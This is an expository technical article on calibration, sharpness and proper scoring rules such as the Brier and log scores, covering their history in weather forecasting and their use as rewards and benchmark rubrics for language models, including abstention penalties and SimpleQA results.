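# Calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules as objectives for AI answers

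## Answers that come with a probability, and what it means to score them

Calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules are statistical concepts for judging stated probabilities, such as a forecaster's "70% chance of rain". They grew out of meteorology. One day's weather can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, but weather services still had to find out which of their forecasters were good. Artificial intelligence researchers now apply these concepts to systems that answer questions.

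Such a system is usually a language model, a neural network that produces text. Asked for the capital of Australia, it can return "Canberra, 97%", where the number is the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as passing up a right one. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard rule by which one should then act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. The rule helps only if the system's 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who reads a model's case report. If the model lacks the knowledge but names Condition A without qualification, the doctor may treat the wrong disease. "Condition A with 60% confidence" gives the doctor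 a candidate diagnosis and a reason to keep looking.

### What training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal parameters to predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text from what came before. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a much smaller set of examples of the output they want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, some procedure assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that received higher rewards more likely.

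The simplest reward is a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. It ignores the stated confidence, so a model with a 30% chance of being right can claim 99% without losing any reward. Another common reward is human approval, graded either by people or by a second model trained to predict their grades. Stated confidence then affects the reward only by influencing the grader, and an answer that agrees with the grader's opinions can score higher than a correct answer that contradicts them. A third reward compares the stated probability with whether the answer turned out to be correct. Under a suitable scoring rule, the model with a 30% chance of being right gets the highest reward, on average, by stating 30%.

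### Calibration, base rate and sharpness

Answers are calibrated when, among those with a stated probability p, a fraction p turn out correct. Of 200 answers at 80%, about 160 should be right. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office, which once explained to the public that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because the forecast describes what happens over many days with that forecast. They also reprint a table from 1920 in which the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, which is within the stated range. It followed 8 of the 15 between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts look a little low. But calibration is hard to measure in groups this small, since one fewer rainy day would have brought the figure down to 47%.

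The base rate is the overall frequency of the outcome. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 620 right, the base rate of correct answers is 62%.

Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities move away from the base rate towards 0 or 1. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 5% on some days and 90% on others is sharper than one who says 30% every day. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. We can therefore compute sharpness before knowing any outcomes, but sharpness alone doesn't make forecasts good. A model that attaches 100% to every answer is as sharp as possible and may be wrong half the time. Calibration is also insufficient by itself, since the model above could attach 62% to each of its 1,000 answers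 and be perfectly calibrated without indicating which answers are more likely to be right.

### Scoring rules, and why squaring works

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer. A scoring rule provides one by scoring a stated probability once the outcome is known. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that states 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is right and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is wrong.

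A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call propriety essential in evaluating forecasts and warn that scores that look sensible can lack it. Their paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, is the standard technical review.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question correctly. If it reports 0.7, it scores 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 1.0, it scores 0 when right and 1 when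 wrong, for an expected score of 0.30, which is 0.09 worse.

Absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks as reasonable as squared error. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The model therefore does better by claiming certainty it does not have.

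| Report, when the true chance is 0.7 | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, raising the reported probability by 0.01 lowers the penalty by 0.01 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.01 if the answer is wrong, whatever the starting report. If the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, every increase lowers the expected penalty, so the best report is 1. Under squared error, the effect of an increase depends on the current report. Near 1, a small increase lowers the penalty only slightly if the answer is right but raises it much more if the answer is wrong. The expected gain and loss balance when the report equals the true chance.

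The same result holds for any true chance. Write p for the chance and r for the report. The expected Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², and multiplying out and regrouping gives

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain r, so the model's report cannot change it. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

These results hold only on average. On any one question, a model that claims 100% and is right scores 0, which beats the 0.09 it would get for an honest report of 70%. Over a hundred questions of the same difficulty, the expected total is 21 for honest reports and 30 for claims of certainty. Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, therefore state the guarantee for a risk-neutral forecaster, one who cares only about the expected score. This assumption suits reinforcement learning, which ordinarily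 maximises expected reward. The notes add that a proper rule stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. A developer can therefore turn the Brier score into a reward by using 1 minus the score. In the example, the honest report then has an expected reward of 0.79 and the claim of certainty 0.70. A rule that gives every report the same score is also proper, since honesty does as well as anything else, but it is useless, so it is worth checking that a rule is strictly proper.

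The example assumed that the true chance was known, but a model has at best an estimate of it. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.9 on questions that it gets right 70% of the time. Under a proper rule, reporting 0.9 gives the best expected score by the model's own estimate. Its actual average score is then 0.25, which is worse than the achievable 0.21 by exactly (0.9 − 0.7)². A proper score therefore removes the advantage of misreporting an estimate and also penalizes a bad estimate. In training, this penalty pushes the reports on such questions from 0.9 down towards 0.7.

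### The chance of an event and the chance of being right

A forecast of rain gives the probability of an event that is the same whoever makes the forecast. The 97% attached to "Canberra" is the probability that this particular answer is correct, since chance plays no part in which city is Australia's capital. The answer's being correct is also an event, with an outcome of 1 or 0 once somebody checks. We can therefore score the probability attached to any answer that someone can check, whether the question is a trivia question, a sum, a diagnosis that a later test can confirm, or a request for a computer program that either passes its tests or fails them.

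A single probability is convenient, but it gives less information than a full set of probabilities. Suppose a model gives diagnosis A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, and answers "A, 50%". If such answers are right half the time, its confidence is calibrated, even if the remaining patients all have C and none has B. Silva Filho and colleagues call this property confidence calibration, and complain that later authors often overlook how much weaker it is than calibration of the whole set.

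Calibrated event probabilities do not guarantee calibrated confidence either, although failures are rare. The survey gives an example with 40 cases and three classes, in which the probabilities for each class match the observed frequencies. Yet in the 20 cases where the classifier's top probability was 0.4, its top choice was right only 7 times, or 35%. This can happen because the two checks pool different cases. The check on event probabilities uses every case in which a given class received 0.4, including those where another class received 0.6 and became the answer, while the check on confidence uses only the cases where 0.4 was the highest probability. Someone who audits an AI's answers has to decide which of the two properties the users need.

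Models are also harder to compare when each one states its confidence in its own answers. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, one getting 62% right and the other 85%, and each gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but the first has a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, about 0.24, and the second has 0.85 × 0.15, about 0.13. The difference comes entirely from how often the answers are right. A model that chooses its answer also chooses, in effect, the event its probability refers to, and this matters once the score becomes a reward.

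### From weather bureaus to language models

W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. According to Border, an American colleague, E. B. Garriott, replied that the public wanted its forecasts "expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms". The idea survived, which raised the problem of how to grade such forecasts.

When Brier (1950) wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* at the US Weather Bureau, the schemes for grading forecasts had a known defect. Forecasters could raise their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system", and it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He remarked that a forecaster who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling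 nobody but himself". In his worked example, it rains on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts score 0.19, against 0.42 for forecasting the 30% base rate every time. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are twice those of the version used here, in which the base rate scores 0.21.

Brier's paper is thin as a proof. Brier states that a forecaster who must give the same number on every occasion does best with the observed frequency, which is a weaker claim than that honesty is best on each occasion, and Border admits to finding the argument hard to follow. The statistician I. J. Good gave a clear example in 1952 with the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is strictly proper, higher is better, and it has no lower limit. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.7 scores −0.36, and giving it 0.01 scores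 −4.6. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of a proper score to Good, and the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

John McCarthy, better known for naming artificial intelligence, stated the general form of all such rules in a 1956 paper. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual probabilities. The paper also asked how to pay him so that he would carry out the same costly experiments his employer would have chosen. The solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the employer's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy had published the general result without a proof, and he told Shubik that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the case of two possible weathers, which McCarthy never looked into. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) gave a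 full proof in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. In the same year, Leonard Savage published a long study of how to elicit a person's own probabilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), that study made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

Band and colleagues applied the weather forecaster's scoring scheme to Llama 2 7B, a small and now old language model. They fine-tuned it on paragraphs containing statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...", then applied reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the log score of the forecasts a reader would make from the model's text. The resulting model was markedly better calibrated than versions they had fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

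A developer who wants to do the same for a question-answering system first needs a policy for which questions the model should decline to answer, because every calculation above assumed that it answers. The developer then sets the objective by deciding what counts as a correct answer and which rule turns a stated probability into a reward. Training must improve the probabilities without making the answers worse. Afterwards, an audit on questions the model has not seen has to establish whether answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, for which users this holds, and whether the probabilities separate good answers from bad.

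## Scoring a model that may say it does not know

A developer can reward honest uncertainty without asking for probabilities by letting the model say "I don't know" and giving that reply a higher score than a wrong answer. Most tests of language models instead give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that admits ignorance scores no better than one that makes something up.

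### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it does not know. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, whereas it is certain to get nothing for "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it does not know.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under accuracy scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. (A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.) An abstention always scores 0. If the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a correct one, the model must give at least one of them some chance of being right, and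 offering that answer has an expected score above 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems, the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know". Ten is a small sample, and some larger collections contain questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. But these ten matter more than most because developers quote many of them when they release a model.

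### The abstention threshold

The remedy is to make a wrong answer cost something. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above 0 only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75. If the model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

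| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance exceeds | Expected score of answering at 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy. The threshold comes from the decision rule in the introduction, which used L = 4. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea of penalizing errors to older work, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that may decline to classify an input. Several national exams in India penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

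A grader can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. With the threshold t = L/(1 + L), a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the best reply is the same under both schemes. The paper's earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

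This score is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the model reports a probability and the grader submits the answer whenever the report is above the threshold. An honest report does at least as well as any other. But with L = 3, a model whose true chance is 0.99 gets the same score if it reports 0.76, since the grader submits the answer either way.

### Two models, before and after an instruction to guess

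SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI reports that its older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 22%, but that o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 26%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer about half of them.

Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again, once with the questions alone and once with an added statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess when unsure.

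| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two. It had been less accurate because it withheld guesses. The instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points. So about one in ten of the withheld guesses was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

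### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if it states how answers will be scored, and a closed rubric if it doesn't. They prefer open rubrics for two reasons. First, some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong capacity limit for an elevator is worse than a made-up acronym, and a model can't adjust for the difference unless it is told how heavily a mistake is penalized. Second, a model that guesses freely will score higher under one penalty and a cautious model under another, so a test with a hidden penalty partly measures which model happens to suit that penalty.

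In February 2026 they tried both kinds on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The documentation of their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The open rubrics offered credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These are the average scores for the first two:

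| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with agreement check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with agreement check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with agreement check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
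| with agreement check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, where the agreement check lowers every model's score, so a developer who cares about that column would leave the check out. The check helps in every other column. The comparison in the open L = 0 column is slightly unfair. Abstaining is pointless there because errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

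Much of the reversal comes from the penalty alone, since the check already helps in the closed L = 1 column. Stating the penalty also lets the same model do well under different penalties. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the plain questions. When the question made clear that errors carried no penalty, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to L = 1, its score at that penalty doubled from 0.07 to 0.14.

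At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero with the rubric stated unless they used the agreement check, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The closed-rubric scores follow from the table, because the researchers collected those answers once and rescored them. At L = 3 they are about −0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, −0.8 for GPT-5 and −0.9 for Grok 4, and at L = 9 they range from −1.8 to −3.7. The closed scores don't show overconfidence, because the models had not been told that errors carried a heavy penalty. The negative open-rubric scores are better evidence, because a score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the submitted answers were right, although the stated rubric made 75% the break-even point.

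Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence. But a model could also estimate its chances fairly well and then fail to apply the threshold, and the scores can't distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether the paper's larger claim is true, that developers would train more honest models if leaderboards adopted such rubrics.

### Announcing payoffs in the prompt alone

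An open rubric works only if models act on it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I-CALM* by changing only the prompt. They asked for a confidence with each answer, announced scores of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers asked for a best guess to check whether the model had withheld a wrong answer or a right one.

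On PopQA, a question set that favours obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with no special instructions answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% wrong. Telling a model only to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a less predictable effect. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B, a small older model, answered 0.2%.

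Zong and colleagues also compared their prompt with a mechanical rule that keeps the same number of answers as the prompt does, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. They measure the quality of abstention as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and report an average improvement of 28.7% over this rule. Their table shows changes of about −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and +78% for Llama, so most of the average gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

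With the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 76%, and 36% of its answers were wrong instead of 43%. But it did not apply the threshold that the payoffs imply. With a penalty of 100, it should answer only when more than 99% sure, yet the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. The negative scores on SimpleQA may therefore be due at least partly to a failure to apply the threshold. A developer who relies on a stated penalty should measure how the model responds to it.

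### One bit or a probability

An answer-or-abstain policy reduces the model's estimate to a single bit. With L = 3, the reader can't distinguish an answer with a 0.76 chance of being right from one with a 0.99 chance, though someone for whom mistakes are harmful enough to justify L = 9 should act only on the second. The reader also can't tell whether the model abstained at 0.70 or at 0.05, and the doctor who could have used "Condition A with 60% confidence" gets no answer. The bit is also a weak training signal, because the score doesn't reward distinguishing 0.76 from 0.99. Averaging the score over many values of L fixes this.

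An auditor can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question under several penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term behavioral calibration for a model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds each stated threshold. If such a model answers at L = 1 and abstains at L = 3, it estimates its chance of being right at between 0.5 and 0.75. The auditor needs neither a stated confidence from the model nor the summed probabilities of every wording of an answer. But each penalty needs a separate run, and the four-penalty experiment on SimpleQA cost $2,779.

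There is still a case for abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and that withholding a doubtful answer may serve them better. They also point out that Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error beside accuracy, and that a model could get a perfect calibration error of 0 by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

Zong and colleagues' results are relevant to whether the model or the software around it should apply the threshold. GPT-5 mini answered the same number of questions either way, but 32% of its answers were wrong with a cutoff on stated confidence, against 36% when the model decided for itself whether to answer. The other two models did better when prompted to decide for themselves, but that prompt included the principles as well as the payoffs, so this is not a clean test. It is probably safer to collect a probability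 for every answer and apply the threshold afterwards. The developer can then change L without new model calls, and can still hide doubtful answers from users who would misread them.

### Who should set the penalty

Ideally, L would match the harm a wrong answer does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this impractical for a benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as a correct answer, no answer and a wrong answer. That ranking is consistent with any positive L.

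The ranking of models depends on the penalty L for a wrong answer. On the rerun figures for plain questions, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini at L = 0 and loses at any penalty above about 0.08. Grok 4 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.49 to 0.37 at L = 0 and trails it by 0.02 to 0.07 at L = 1, although Kalai and colleagues warn that their comparison of models was not controlled. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that uses L = 1. Kalai and colleagues consider the resulting 50% confidence threshold better than the usual 0% but still wrong for many uses. A benchmark designer can avoid much of the argument over which penalty to use by stating the penalty and reporting results at several values, since even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the model is told what it is.

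Deployment is harder, because users rarely say how sure they need an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. Somebody then has to choose a default value of L, which should be different for a hospital and a quiz app. The organization deploying the model usually knows more about how serious the model's errors are than the company that trained it.

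Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is in error. If the key marks 3% of a perfect model's answers wrong, the model scores 0.97 at L = 0 but only 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 at L = 9.

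## Choosing a proper scoring rule

A developer can score an answer under many penalties for wrong answers instead of choosing one. The model states a probability once, and the reward adds up what the answer would have scored under each penalty. Weighting the penalties differently gives different scoring rules. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes/no outcome comes from some choice of weights.

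### Adding up answer-or-abstain bets

For example, the penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 from the SimpleQA experiment correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The grader submits the model's answer under every penalty whose threshold is below the stated probability. A model that states 0.8 therefore answers under the first three penalties and abstains under the fourth. It earns 3 points if it is right and loses 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 points if it is wrong.

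Suppose the true chance is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Reporting 0.6 would leave out the favorable third bet and lower the expected score to 1.4. Reporting 0.95 would add the unfavorable fourth bet and lower it to 0.6. But reports of 0.76 and 0.89 have the same expected score as 0.8, since no threshold separates them.

Using every threshold between 0 and 1 closes these gaps. Give the bet at threshold t a weight w(t), and let r be the stated probability. The total over all thresholds below r is an integral:

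right answer: ∫₀ʳ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ʳ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

Each bet has a positive expected score exactly when the true chance is above its threshold. An honest report enters all the good bets and none of the bad ones, so the rule is proper. If every threshold has a positive weight, any other report misses some good bets or enters some bad ones, so the rule is strictly proper.

The weight 2(1 − t) gives one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. A right answer earns ∫₀ʳ 2(1 − t) dt = 2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)². For a wrong answer, the factor (1 − t) cancels, which leaves −∫₀ʳ 2t dt = −r². A model that states 0.7 earns 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. The extra point does not depend on r, so it does not change which confidence is best to report, but it stops a model from gaining by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

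The weight 1/t gives the log score. A wrong answer scores −∫₀ʳ 1/(1 − t) dt = ln(1 − r). For a right answer, the integral of 1/t from 0 to r is infinite, so we instead subtract the value of the good bets the model missed, those between r and 1, which gives a score of −∫ᵣ¹ dt/t = ln r. This doesn't change the difference in score between any two reports, so the incentive is the same. The log score has no lower limit because the integral of 1/t diverges at 0.

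In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) proved that a method of this kind includes proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions as special cases. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof. The version with the payoffs used here comes from Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

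### Savage's curve and its tangents

Leonard Savage gave the other standard construction of proper scoring rules in a 1971 study. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true chance is p. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, G(p) = −p(1 − p). This curve is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5, and is convex, so it bends upwards everywhere.

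Now fix a report r and let the true chance p vary. The expected score is p times the score for being right plus (1 − p) times the score for being wrong, which is a straight line when drawn against p. The line meets the curve at p = r, where the report is honest. If the rule is proper, the line never rises above the curve, because a misreport would then beat honesty. The line is therefore a tangent, and its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the two scores:

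right answer: G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

wrong answer: G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′ is the slope of the curve. For a report of 0.9, the height is −0.09 and the slope is 0.8, so the score is −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't. These are the negative squared errors. If the true chance is 0.7, the tangent has a height of −0.25 there and the curve has a height of −0.21, so the misreport lowers the expected score by 0.04.

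Conversely, any convex curve produces a proper rule, and a strictly convex one produces a strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of this result.

The two constructions are closely related. With a single threshold t, the honest expected score is 0 up to t and then rises in a straight line, so its curve has a kink at t. Adding many of these curves, with weight w(t) on threshold t, gives a smooth curve G whose curvature is G″(t) = w(t)/(1 − t). Gneiting and Raftery show that Savage's form, stated rigorously, covers a slightly larger class of rules than Schervish's theorem, although Schervish had suggested that his was more general.

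### Which users the weight stands for

*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) interprets the weights in terms of decisions. In its example, Alice should take an umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5, given how much she dislikes getting wet and carrying an umbrella for nothing. An error in her probability leads her to the wrong choice only if it puts her on the wrong side of 2/5. If she doesn't yet know which decision she will face, she can average the losses over the possible decisions. The weight on a threshold is the chance that she faces a decision with that threshold, multiplied by how much is at stake in it.

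These weights depend on how the payoffs are scaled. Levinstein sets the loss at threshold t to t for acting wrongly and 1 − t for wrongly holding back, so the two losses always add to 1. On this scale, the weight is the curvature G″. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while the log score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99.

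A developer who overlooks how the payoffs are scaled can end up with an unintended rule. On Levinstein's scale, giving every threshold equal weight produces the Brier score. If the payoff is instead 1 for a right answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, equal weights produce a score of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident mistake then grows without limit as r approaches 1, because these payoffs already make the stakes much larger at high thresholds.

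The Brier score suits a developer who doesn't know what users will do with the answers. Levinstein argues for it using the example of a ticket that pays $2 if some claim is true and is offered at a random price between $0 and $2. The log score suits users for whom small differences in probability near 0% or 100% matter a lot. For example, a 1% chance of a house fire justifies a more expensive insurance policy than a 0.01% chance does. But the log score also rewards distinctions between probabilities so small that the difference doesn't matter to users. Hardly any householder would act differently if the chance of a fire were one in a million rather than one in ten million.

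Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to avoid averaging over thresholds. They drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and scored the reply under it. Their small model, Qwen3-4B, refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of 0. They then had the model state a probability and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which leaves the software to decide when to abstain.

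### How the rules differ

The other two kinds of rule in common use are the spherical score and the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²). In the beta family, the developer sets the weight directly by choosing two numbers, α and β. The weight is then proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1) on Levinstein's scale. Beta(1,1) is half the Brier score.

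| Rule | Largest penalty | Where the weight is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | limited | equal everywhere |
| Log | unlimited | near 0 and 1 |
| Spherical | limited | near 0.5, about 2.8 times the weight at 0 or 1 |
| Beta(2,8) | limited | near 0.125 |
| Beta(8,8) | limited | near 0.5, with almost none near 0 or 1 |

The log score and the Brier score differ most clearly in how they treat near-certainty. Suppose a model assigns 99.9% confidence to answers that are right 99% of the time. Its expected Brier score is worse by 0.000081 than if it had assigned 99%, the same loss as from assigning 50.9% to answers that are right half the time. Its expected log score is worse by 0.014, about 87 times the loss from the 50.9% error. Both scores give the same losses for a rare event when a model assigns 0.1% to something that happens 1% of the time.

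The log score's sensitivity makes it vulnerable to bad labels. If 3% of the answer key is wrong, as OpenAI estimates for SimpleQA, a model that is always right and always reports 99.99% confidence loses an average of about 0.28 per question because of the wrong labels under the log score, against 0.03 under the Brier score. Developers usually clip the probabilities, for instance to between 0.001 and 0.999, so that no answer can score below −6.9, but the clipped score no longer rewards a model for distinguishing 99.9% from 99.99%.

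The beta family allows the two kinds of mistake to have different maximum penalties. Under Beta(2,8), the penalty is 0.8 for stating 0% for something that happens, but only 0.2 for stating 100% for something that does not. Beta(2,8) would be a poor choice for a question-answering system whose users act only on answers with stated confidence above 80%. Beta(8,2) would fit them better because it puts most of its weight on high thresholds.

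With only two outcomes, every scoring rule depends only on the probability given to what happened, because that fixes the other probability. With three or more, the log score still has this property, but the Brier score does not. If B is the correct diagnosis for the earlier patient, with A at 0.5, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2, the log score is ln 0.3 however the remaining 0.7 is divided. Brier's original sum over all the outcomes is 0.78, but it would be 0.98 if the model had put the whole 0.7 on A. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, the only proper scores with this property are the log score and simple adjustments of it. Bernardo thought the property desirable for judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists have disagreed, preferring scores that give some credit for a forecast close to the actual value. The property is useful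 for language models because a developer can compute the score from the probability of the correct answer, without listing all the wrong ones.

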